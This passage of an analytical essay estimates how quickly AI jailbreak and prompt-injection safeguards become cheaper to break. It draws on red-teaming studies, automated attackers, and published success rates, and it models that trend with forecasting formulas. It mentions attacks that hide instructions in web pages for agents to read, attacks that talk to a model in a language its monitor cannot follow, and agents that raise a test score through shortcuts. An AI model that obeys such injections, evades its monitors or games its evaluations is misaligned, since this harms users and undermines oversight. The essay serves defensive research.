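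Suppose an improved attack breaks even the safest target on 1% of tries. The exponential factor alone then multiplies the failure rate by 0.37 after 100 tries and by about 1/23,000 after 1,000. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, going from 100 tries to 1,000 would only halve the failure rate.

In Halder and colleagues' experiments, a strong attack pushed the small model Llama-3.2-3B well away from the power law, while the larger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it under attack. The change therefore depends on how strong the attack is relative to the safeguard. A forecaster who measures α with today's attacks and assumes that better ones will only lower the curve could badly underestimate them. A forecast could also be too high if some targets can't be broken at all, as in the second row of the invented table, because the curve then flattens and extra tries achieve nothing.

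### When attackers' models improve

Attackers who use AI models to write their jailbreaks can make every try stronger by switching to a better model. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The researchers first removed the attacking models' own refusals. Each attacking model then used up to four published methods on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 tries per request, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair.

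They measured the ability of both models with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects, and defined the capability gap as the attacker's log-odds of a correct answer minus the target's. The typical relationship was

log-odds of a successful attack = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

When the models are equally capable, the gap is zero and, by this formula, the attack succeeds about 31% of the time. Against a target that scores 80% on the exam, an attacker that scores 62%, like the strongest in the study, succeeds on about 9% of requests, and one that scores 90% succeeds on 65%.

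A frozen safeguard's target keeps the same score while attackers get access to better models, so the success rate climbs even if nobody invents a new attack method. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever someone publishes the weights of a much stronger model. In Anthropic's tests with Anvil, stronger versions of Claude likewise tended to break more safeguards. If each new target improves as much as the attackers do, however, the gap between them and the predicted success rate stay constant.

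The formula also predicts that people will become less effective attackers as models overtake them. Panfilov and colleagues represented a human expert by an exam score of 89.8%, which is a convenient assumption rather than a measurement. People can invent methods beyond the four published ones, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test that ability.

The link between exam scores and attack success is a correlation, and it has exceptions. Four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models, resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of heavier safety training. Attackers' success also correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering, so general ability may be a proxy for persuasiveness. A target's exam score also doesn't reflect any separate classifier protecting it. The formula is more useful for predicting the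 direction of change than the success rate against a particular product.

### Recent prompt injection results

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed success rates for prompt injection in its system cards, the reports that accompany its models. The table lists the main figures for successive models, each from a different kind of test. "Added safeguards" are protections outside the model.

| Model and test | Source | Tries | Success rate |
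|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | The Decoder | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | VentureBeat | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | VentureBeat | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | VentureBeat | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.8, coding, adaptive attacker | VentureBeat | 1 | 7.03% |
| The same, with added safeguards | VentureBeat | 1 | 2.09% |

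The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

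The environment affects the success rate at least as much as the model does. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in one environment, but most succeeded in another. In coding tests, the success rate rose from 0% for Opus 4.6 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8. This doesn't necessarily mean that Opus 4.8 is weaker, because a change in the attacks or the environment could also explain the rise.

In the graphical interface, going from 1 try to 200 cut the attacker's failure rate against Opus 4.6 from 82.2% to 21.4%, which corresponds to an average α of about 0.25. If every try had the same chance of success, practically no target would have survived 200 tries. The added safeguards reduced the success rate after 200 tries, but it remained above 50%.

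Opus 5's results are much better, but a test with 15 attempts is weak evidence about longer attacks. If all targets were equally hard, a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts would grow to about 13% after 100 and 74% after 1,000. If the successes all came from a few weak targets and the rest were unbreakable, the rate would stay at 2.0%. Even zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 2.3% in similar scenarios.

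### Bans, related tries and mistaken judges

All these curves depend on the number of tries, which an operator can limit. Suppose an attacker has a *p* = 1% chance of success on each try, and each failed try has a *q* = 5% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker would almost certainly succeed eventually if there were no bans, but the chance of succeeding before a ban is *p*/(*p* + *q* − *pq*), or about 17%. Using five separate accounts would raise it to about 60%.

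A daily request limit makes an attack take longer but doesn't change its success rate after a given number of tries. At 50 tries a day, 10,000 tries take more than six months, and in that time the operator may repair the weakness or replace the model.

Bans and limits help less against prompt injection. An attacker can hide instructions on a popular web page once and get another try each time somebody's agent reads it. The number of tries can therefore be large, and they come from the accounts of users who have done nothing wrong.

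Tries are also rarely independent, since a classifier that blocks a message will usually block an identical one. The rewordings in Angell and colleagues' experiment suggest that varied tries help far more than copies. An attacker who also learns from each failure can raise the chance of success on later tries. None of the fitted curves includes this kind of learning, which can make a large difference. For example, the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences that had seemed nearly perfect in their original tests.

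Errors by the automatic judge accumulate with the number of tries. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge mistakenly flags one refusal in a thousand. After 1,000 tries per request, the attack will appear to have succeeded on 63% of requests (1 − 0.999^1,000). With 10,000 answers per request, as in Angell and colleagues' experiment, an error rate of one in 10,000 would have the same effect if the errors were independent. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and some of the 74% they report for Llama-3.1-8B may come from such errors.

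Real judges are far less accurate than that on difficult cases. Topol compared one judge's labels with human labels for 749 answers and found that they differed on 17.1% of them. Results also vary between judges. When Feng and colleagues tested random spelling changes on Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate after 1,000 tries was 97.6% according to one judge and 88.0% according to the other. The corresponding failure rates are 2.4% and 12%, a fivefold difference that carries over into any forecast based on failures.

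An attacker who collects 10,000 answers in the hope that one is useful also needs a way to identify it. This is easy for a computer exploit, because the attacker can run the code and see whether it works. Checking instructions in chemistry or biology may take expertise or a laboratory, and an attacker who had those might not need the model's help.

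## Do defences improve as fast as attacks?

Developers strengthen their safeguards from one model to the next, and for a few closed models the effort needed to break them has risen faster than attackers could reduce it. Other safeguards have improved much less, and attackers who adapt to a particular defence have beaten most published defences. Both attackers and defenders now use AI agents. Early results suggest that these agents help defenders a great deal when the defenders have money, control the model and train it against many kinds of attack.

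### From ten minutes to seven hours

The clearest sign of progress comes from two tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In each test, its experts looked for a universal jailbreak that would make a leading AI system answer requests about the misuse of biology. They needed 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

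AISI counted the expert time needed to find an attack that got the model to comply with most of these requests. That figure doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. AISI also expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

Part of the 40-fold difference between the two times reflects whether a ready-made attack existed. The experts spent 10 minutes on the earlier system, finding and exploiting a weakness that was already public. The 7 hours they spent on the later system included inventing a new attack. If that attack became public and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the later system might also fall within minutes.

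On the other hand, the testers had six more months of experience when they tested the later system, so the ratio already reflects any progress they made in that time. With their earlier skills, they might have needed even longer.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and AISI doesn't name them, so outsiders can't tell whether one company made both. If the 40-fold rise in six months continued, the time needed for a jailbreak would double about every five weeks and exceed 11,000 hours after another year. Later evidence doesn't suggest anything like this. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. That test covered hacking rather than biology, so it doesn't show that biology safeguards have stopped improving, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from the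 earlier rise.

Expert hours also exclude automated work. According to The Star, the team used its own algorithm to send one system thousands of automated prompts. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. If software takes over more of the search, expert hours per jailbreak could fall even while total effort rises.

### Uneven gains

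Davies, the head of AISI's red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric", but the differences are large. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biology and about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Recent models from different companies took from half an hour to 5 hours. According to a summary of the talk, models with public weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Companies have concentrated their defences on a few dangers, and some of their monitoring models cover only one. AISI suggests that topics with few harmless uses are also easier to defend, because the developer can block more requests without hindering ordinary users. Even within a defended topic, some systems answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak.

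An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job. In FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, for example, two of the four models withstood the search for a successful attack, but an attacker could use one of the others, which cost less than $300 to break. Better safeguards at the most careful companies therefore do little to stop an attacker if a less careful company's model is good enough.

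More capable models tended to be only slightly more resistant to attack when AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. A straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so a model's score hardly helps predict how well it resists attack.

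A more capable model can even be easier to attack, because an attacker may be able to communicate with it in a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it doesn't understand. Davies concludes that the gains in robustness have come mainly from companies' investment in classifiers and additional training.

Panfilov and colleagues found that attacks fail more often as the target becomes more capable relative to the attacker. Their finding doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because they used AI attackers and known methods against targets without separate classifiers, whereas AISI used attacks that people had devised in a competition. For forecasting, the two results suggest that attackers benefit almost automatically from better general-purpose models, while defenders have to work for most of their improvement.

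### A history of broken defences

The strongest evidence that defences lag behind attacks comes from researchers who broke published defences by designing attacks for each one. Much of this evidence concerns image classifiers, which people have tried to protect against adversarial examples for more than a decade.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at one leading conference. Seven of them hid the information that attack programs use to alter an image step by step until it is misclassified, but left the classifier nearly as easy to fool. The researchers recovered or replaced this information, which let them break six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

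The remaining two defences used adversarial training, which means generating attacks and training the classifier to withstand them. The better one still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, while five of the seven flawed defences scored 5% or less. Adversarial training was a real improvement, but a classifier that an attacker can fool about half the time is far from secure.

Researchers then tested their defences more carefully, using attacks tailored to each one. Almost none did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 of the recent defences they examined, and found that most gave no protection at all. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the defences' inventors had tried.

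More computing power alone seemed unlikely to solve the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) estimated that matching people's robustness on a standard set of small images would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of that year's leading chips. The estimate is based on 2024 training methods, so better methods would lower it.

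The same pattern appeared in language models. Nasr and colleagues beat all 12 of the defences they chose, which fall into four groups.

| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success rate of tailored attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protective wording added to the prompt | 3 | above 95% for each |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate models that detect attacks | 4 | above 90% for three, 71% for one |
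| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't meant to know about | 2 | success in every case for one, 95% for the other |

One of the trained models allowed 2% of attacks in its original test and 96% in the new one. Combining several detectors didn't stop the attacks either. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of protection, because they block unsophisticated attackers and are easy to add.

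These studies show that defences that are not updated tend to fail against informed, determined attackers. They provide less evidence about how much effort an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to learn whether a defence could be beaten, rather than how hard it was to beat. No operator closed accounts or repaired weaknesses during the attacks. Many of the defences also came from academic groups with far smaller budgets than the companies whose models AISI tested.

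AISI also found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so its results are compatible with the history of broken defences. They suggest that a company can make its defences much harder to break without making them unbreakable.

### Training against an automated attacker

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failure of the trained models to training on fixed collections of attacks. In image recognition, training brought lasting gains only when the developer generated new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a large-scale version of this approach for language models.

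GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It practised against a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting it and completing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs, which shape a model's behaviour after it has learned from large collections of text.

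In a copy of an earlier prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. People had done better in the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, where a group of more than 500 succeeded in all of a selected set of cases and an automated search succeeded in 69%. The contests had different targets and rules, so the figures don't measure how much automated attackers improved in between.

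OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a kind of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also tested for needless refusals and found that the model's ordinary abilities hadn't suffered.

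A sixfold reduction in four months means failures halved about every seven weeks. That is much faster than other fields suggest the cost of an attack would halve at the human pace of research, which is every eight months to three and a half years. But the sixfold figure compares only two models on one benchmark, at a time when OpenAI was rapidly increasing the computing power behind its automated attackers. Like the speed-up from a sudden increase in research effort, this pace may not last.

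GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is the least useful figure for predicting how well other attackers will do, because the model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that about 3.8% of "stronger" injections still succeed, and that the risk adds up over hundreds of attempts, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5.

OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so outsiders would have to train their own attacker. Anthropic has a similar advantage with Anvil. A developer can run such a system for weeks before releasing a model, with access that no outsider has, and fix the weaknesses it finds.

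### Automated research on defences

GPT-Red supplies attacks for training, but people at OpenAI designed that training. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), agents designed the training too. The study, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, covers ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks and obeying prompt injections.

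For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tested them on a small open model. Each test allowed about half an hour of training on one processor. The agents shared their results and continued for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the trained models on several safety benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly damaged their general abilities.

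The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on benchmarks that the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for people.

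The contest favoured the agents because they could try repeatedly, while people had to submit an idea without testing and revising it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it somewhat. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison of ability. They see the agents as a cheap source of promising methods for people to refine, since each agent cost about $4 an hour and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

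The agents also depended on published work, as the attack agents in *Claudini* did. In a test on flattery, they closed 29.4% of the gap when they surveyed the literature first and 20.7% when they didn't, though each figure comes from a single run. Defenders, like attackers, may therefore improve quickly while they have old ideas left to try, and more slowly afterwards.

Some of the methods may have harmed the models in ways that the safety scores don't measure. In all ten cases, the trained models became worse at following detailed instructions. For five behaviours, including jailbreaks and prompt injection, their score on this fell by 9.5 to 12 percentage points, a loss large enough to matter to a company that sells a model. However, the study's check could detect only losses of about 11 to 13 points or more, so it couldn't reliably distinguish these drops from chance.

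It is less certain whether such methods work on commercial models. In one trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, not far below the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. But in an earlier experiment, nine instances of Claude Opus 4.6 beat a human team at a different kind of alignment research, and the gain vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

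None of these results shows how the trained models would hold up against someone who attacks them for days. The benchmarks contain fixed attacks, and the audits generate new ones but last at most five turns of conversation. The history of broken defences suggests that a persistent attacker would do considerably better.

### More attacks or more kinds of attack

If agents can produce thousands of successful attacks, developers could train on all of them to try to improve security. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. It used each tool to try to hijack Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by prompt injection in 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded in 69% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded in 33% and collected 4,282.

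The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar attacks. The most successful attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks and the other copy in 27.5%. Training on the larger collection gave worse results in three of the four combinations of model and training method.

The experiment compares two trained agents, so it doesn't show that training made either worse than an untrained one. It is also small. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the percentages amount to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40, and that the researchers chose tasks in which simple attacks had already worked on the unprotected model. In the other three combinations, the two collections differed by only one or two tasks. The results are better evidence that a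 larger collection doesn't necessarily help than that it does harm.

He and colleagues think the tools kept rewording a few successful tricks. Both tools have features that encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording rather than in the underlying idea. To test this explanation, the researchers sorted the attacks by strategy and measured how well each tool's attacks covered the strategies in a separate set. Coverage stopped improving early in the run for both tools, even as the number of successful attacks kept growing.

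PIPETTE gives the attacking model an extra reward for a successful attack that uses a new strategy. It also trains the defending agent differently, so the improvement can't be credited to the variety of attacks alone. Attackers who kept revising their injections for about 250 tries hijacked the resulting agents in at most 10% of the 40 tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks with this protection, compared with 62% without it.

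Standard training often did worse at preserving performance on ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the comparison, completed 40% of these tasks before training and between 15% and 30% afterwards. An agent that stops whenever a document looks suspicious is hard to hijack but of little use.

Lack of variety could be a weakness of automated defence more generally. If a developer trained its defences only on attacks from a system like Anvil, which tried fewer kinds of attack than people did, it might leave gaps that an imaginative person could find. OpenAI plans to keep using human testers alongside GPT-Red.

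### Which side does automation favour?

Athalye and colleagues describe a basic advantage for attackers, who need only one way past a defence, while the defender has to show that none exists. The defender must also let honest users through. Suppose a service handles ten million conversations a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless conversations will interrupt about 100,000 of them a day. When a new attack resembles an ordinary request, the developer must either block more harmless conversations or leave the attack unblocked. Anthropic's revised classifier for Fable 5, for example, flagged more harmless coding requests.

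Automation also removes the protection that defenders got from the shortage of expert time. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that attacks tailored to a particular defence could not be automated, because each one took an expert's judgement. Many safeguards may have survived only because no expert had spent time on them. Agents that can study a defence and adapt to it greatly reduce the expert time such attacks need.

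But the operator of a closed model has advantages that the academic defences lacked. Before anyone else has access, its agents can test the model using the weights and the classifiers' scores. After release, the operator sees the traffic, including failed attacks. One repair protects every user at once, and attackers who work separately may then each have to find a new attack that works.

An invented example shows how these advantages interact. Suppose a safeguard has 100 weaknesses, and the developer has a 90% chance of finding and repairing each one before release. Attackers then have a 10% chance of finding each weakness that remains. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)^100, or about 63%. Now suppose agents raise the developer's rate to 99% and the attackers' rate to 20%. The chance that attackers find at least one weakness falls to about 18%, even though they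 are twice as likely to find each one that remains.

The result changes if the developer's agents can never find five of the 100 weaknesses because these require a kind of attack the agents don't try. Attackers with a 20% chance of finding each of the five will find at least one about 67% of the time, however thoroughly the developer searches for the rest. Running the same search with more computing power wouldn't help, but a different search might. The example also optimistically assumes that every repair works and creates no new weakness.

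Much therefore depends on whether developers use these advantages. A company that spends heavily on automated testing may stay ahead of most attackers, while one that spends little gives them better tools without improving its safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights can still have agents test the model before release, but gives up the advantages that come afterwards.

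## What forecast follows when the parts are combined, and how can it be tested?

A single formula can combine the halving time of the effort an attack requires with the speed-up from agents. For a safeguard that takes 430 expert hours to break today, the formula gives anything from seven months to thirty years before breaking it takes one hour, depending on the inputs. Most of the spread comes from not knowing how much agents speed up attack research, and even this range may be too narrow, judging by the record of earlier AI forecasts.

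### A frozen safeguard

If nobody changes the safeguard, its cost to break after *t* months is

cost = starting cost × 2^(−*s* × *t* / *T*)

Here *T* is the halving time in months at the human pace of research, and *s* is the research speed-up from agents. Agents add no speed if *s* is 1, and the cost halves three times as often if *s* is 3.

The 430 hours come from the biology bounty in which human testers found one severe jailbreak. Reducing 430 hours to one takes log₂ 430 = 8.75 halvings, so the wait is 8.75 × *T* / *s*. If the halving time *T* is eight months, the wait is about 70 months at *s* = 1, 23 months at *s* = 3 and 7 months at *s* = 10.

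These inputs are illustrative. The values of *T* come from other fields, the values of *s* are assumptions, and one success in 430 hours gives a rough estimate of how many hours the next one would take.

The formula also assumes that the speed-up lasts, which under the research production law requires effort to keep growing. If *T* is eight months, λ and β are both 0.5, and effort jumps tenfold once and then stays level, the speed-up starts at roughly threefold and then fades. The work needed for an attack then takes about 12 years to fall to one hour, compared with 22 months if the speed-up lasted. The forecast without agents is shorter than 12 years, at 70 months, because it uses a constant halving time, which already assumes that research effort keeps rising.

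The speed-up could also grow suddenly. Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in some fields. If *s* stayed at 1 for six months and then rose to 10, the time needed for an attack would reach one hour after about 12 months, whereas a forecast based on *s* just before the change would have been 70 months.

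### Jumps and upgrades

A discovery that cuts the cost tenfold is equivalent to 3.3 halvings at once. If one such discovery comes in time, it shortens the wait by 38%, whatever the values of *T* and *s*.

The timing of jumps makes the forecast less certain. Suppose jumps arrive at random, once every five years on average, while ordinary progress continues with *T* at eight months and *s* at 1. There is then a 31% chance that no jump comes and the wait remains 70 months. The median wait falls to 43 months, and there is a 16% chance that two or more jumps make it even shorter. The five-year average is a guess, because attack research is too new to show how often large discoveries occur over the long run.

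Upgrades to the safeguard make attacks harder. Anthropic's newer classifiers for hidden reasoning roughly tripled the number of requests Anvil needed, which cancels 1.6 halvings. With *T* at eight months, attackers need about 13 months to make up for that at *s* = 1, four months at *s* = 3, and five or six weeks at *s* = 10.

If the operator managed such an upgrade every six months, the time needed for an attack at *s* = 1 would about triple each year and never fall to one hour. At *s* = 3 it would still fall, but it would reach one hour after 66 months instead of 23. At *s* = 10 the upgrades would delay attackers by only about a month.

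| Case | *s* = 1 | *s* = 3 | *s* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth progress, *T* = 8 months | 70 months | 23 months | 7 months |
| Smooth progress, *T* = 12 months | 105 months | 35 months | 10 months |
| Smooth progress, *T* = 42 months | 367 months | 122 months | 37 months |
| *T* = 8 months, one tenfold jump | 43 months | 14 months | 4 months |
| *T* = 8 months, threefold upgrade every six months | never | 66 months | 8 months |

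The last row assumes that agents help only the attackers. If they also made upgrades *s* times as frequent, the cost would rise in all three columns, fastest at *s* = 10. The direction of the trend therefore depends on which side speeds up more. Defensive research may not depend on human ideas, because *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that giving agents human ideas as a starting direction didn't improve the results. But nobody has published how often a company can triple the strength of a real safeguard.

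### Sampling the inputs

The table doesn't show how likely each case is. To get probabilities, a forecaster can give each input a range, draw a random value from each range, calculate the wait, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of the results reflects the combined uncertainty in the inputs.

As an illustration, let *T* lie between 8 and 42 months, *s* between 1.3 and 10, and the starting effort between 43 and 4,300 hours, with all values equally likely on a logarithmic scale. For smooth progress against a frozen safeguard, the median wait is about 3.6 years. The middle 90% of results range from about 1 to 13 years, and 24% of results are shorter than two years.

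The longest wait in that 90% range is about 14 times the shortest. This ratio would fall to about 6 if we knew the speed-up exactly, or to about 8 if we knew the halving time exactly. Knowing the starting cost would barely help, because a tenfold error there adds or removes only 3.3 halvings. This ranking depends on the ranges assumed for the inputs, but the speed-up also has the least evidence behind it. Researchers could measure it by giving matched teams the same frozen safeguard, letting only some of them use agents, and comparing how far each team lowers the cost of an attack over several months.

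Sampling can't account for possibilities the formula leaves out. Some safeguards, like many textbook problems, may hardly become easier to break. If a forecaster gives that possibility a 20% chance, the probability of reaching one hour within two years drops from 24% to 19%. The forecaster can add jumps and a fading speed-up in the same way, giving each its own probability.

### How earlier forecasts did

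The closest past test of such a forecast concerns image classifiers. In August 2021, Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's research group organised a contest in which 60 to 70 forecasters predicted the best results on four AI benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the share of images in a standard set that a classifier still labels correctly under attack.

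| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. The shortfall was fairly small, and the result lay within the forecasters' 90% range. The results for mathematics and exams lay outside their ranges. If the four ranges had been accurate and independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside them would have been only 5%. More experienced forecasters did little better on mathematics. A group that Steinhardt paid separately had put the chance of a score above 50% by 2026 at only about one in four.

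Robustness continued to improve slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* reports that the best result reached about 71% in 2023, so classifiers passed the level forecast for June 2022 a year late. The study's best classifier reached 74% in 2024. The share of images on which the best classifier failed therefore fell from 33% in mid-2022 to 26% in 2024. At that pace, the failure rate would take about five years to halve.

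These errors would all lead a forecast to underestimate attacks. Attack agents benefit from general ability, which grew faster than forecasters expected, while the one defence in the contest improved more slowly than they expected. But this evidence on defences covers only one defence over one year, and OpenAI's sixfold reduction in failures within four months shows that defences can sometimes improve much faster.

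Some forecasts for the following year were better. The best mathematics result in June 2023 was 69.6%, close to the middle of both Steinhardt's forecast and the combined forecast on the public website Metaculus. The exam result again fell far outside the range the contest's forecasters gave. Expertise in the subject doesn't seem to give forecasters a reliable advantage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in 2022. On the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records did about equally well overall.

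### Anthropic's early finish

No published forecast gives the cost of breaking a specific safeguard at a future date. The closest is a target Anthropic set on 19 February 2026, whose wording and outcome appear in its *Previous goals* (2026). The company wanted to have an internal method by 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as capable as all its bug bounty participants combined. It would judge success by whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

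Anthropic had a technical approach in mind and expressed "moderate confidence", but warned that progress on a research problem may be hard to predict. It completed the goal with Anvil on 6 October, about 12 weeks early, after 229 of the 316 days it had allowed.

This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction by an outsider, since Anthropic was working towards the goal and never said what probability "moderate confidence" stood for. The company also delayed another goal on the same list, moving the deadline for the first phase of a computer security project from 15 May to 30 September because it had put the staff on other work. Even so, the people with the most information about automated attacks expected them to take longer than they did.

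The smooth formula would probably have missed the change as well. The biology bounty lasted more than seven weeks, and Anvil found better jailbreaks in one to two days, so the calendar time fell by a factor of at least 25 to 49, or 4.6 to 5.6 halvings. With *T* at eight months, that many halvings would take 37 to 45 months at *s* = 1 and 12 to 15 months at *s* = 3. The goal was met seven and a half months after it was set, which would require an *s* of about 5 or 6.

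But that figure doesn't measure the speed-up, because it compares two kinds of attacker working on the same classifiers, while the formula describes how methods improve over time. Much of the drop came from replacing people typing messages with many agent sessions running in parallel day and night. A change like this can happen as soon as agents are good enough to do the work, so a forecaster would have to add it to the formula as a jump with its own probability and date.

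The size of the jump also depends on the unit. In the tests on hidden reasoning, Anvil needed 235 times fewer requests than the experts to find its first serious leak. 智东西 also gives the totals for that campaign, about 2.04 million requests by the experts and 132,000 by Anvil, which differ by a factor of only 15. An Anvil attack takes almost no expert hours, since people only set up the run. A forecast in expert hours stops being useful once agents do most of the work, so forecasters should count dollars or requests instead.

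### Objections to the method

The initial forecast depends heavily on the reference class. Someone who compared attacks with the median textbook algorithm would set *T* at five years, and the wait at *s* = 1 would be 44 years instead of six. But measurements can soon correct this first guess. Suppose one forecaster expects the cost of breaking a frozen safeguard to halve every three months, and another expects it to halve every two years. Over six months, the first expects a fourfold drop and the second a 16% drop. Even a test that misjudged the drop by a factor of 1.5 could show which forecaster was closer.

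Such a test needs a target that stays the same, so developers would have to keep old models and their classifiers. Repeated tests needn't take long. 智东西 describes a set of 79 sessions that Anthropic prepared for Anvil, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. With this set, an evaluation took three hours instead of about a day and still ranked the versions of the classifier in the same order. Anthropic uses the set to compare defences. Researchers could also run a similar set against a frozen safeguard every year, although old strategies would give little warning of an entirely new kind of attack.

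A harder problem is that researchers mostly publish successes, which makes safeguards look easier to break than they are. Suppose ten teams attack a safeguard. Two succeed after 50 hours each, and the other eight give up after 100 hours each. If only the successful teams publish, breaking the safeguard appears to take 50 hours. Counting all 900 hours the ten teams worked gives a better estimate, 450 hours per success, assuming that the chance of success per hour is constant. Failed attempts are therefore useful data. The expert teams that found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5 and FAR.AI's search on Fable 5 all helped to set a lower limit on the effort needed.

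Registering tests before they start would reveal failures, but not the successes that attackers keep secret, so estimates of an attack's cost based on public results would still be too high.

Finally, agents can learn to raise a score without improving the attack. The usual remedy is to withhold part of the test from the agent. Skye and Eam (2026), in *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, did this in defensive work, where the same problem arises. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 12 hours to restore the safe behaviour of a small open model whose refusals had been removed. The agent could test its work on 338 questions as often as it liked, but was tested on another 337 only after it had committed to a final version.

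Testing an agent on withheld questions can show that it has merely fitted its work to the ones it practised on, but it won't expose a trick that works on every question of that kind, like the shortcut in *Claudini*. Both of Skye and Eam's sets came from the same two collections, so a more reliable test would use questions from another source and a second judge that the agent has never encountered. Even then, the score would be an indirect measure. Anthropic describes the automated audits in its research on defensive agents as "only proxies" for how models misbehave in the real world.

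### A question that can be scored

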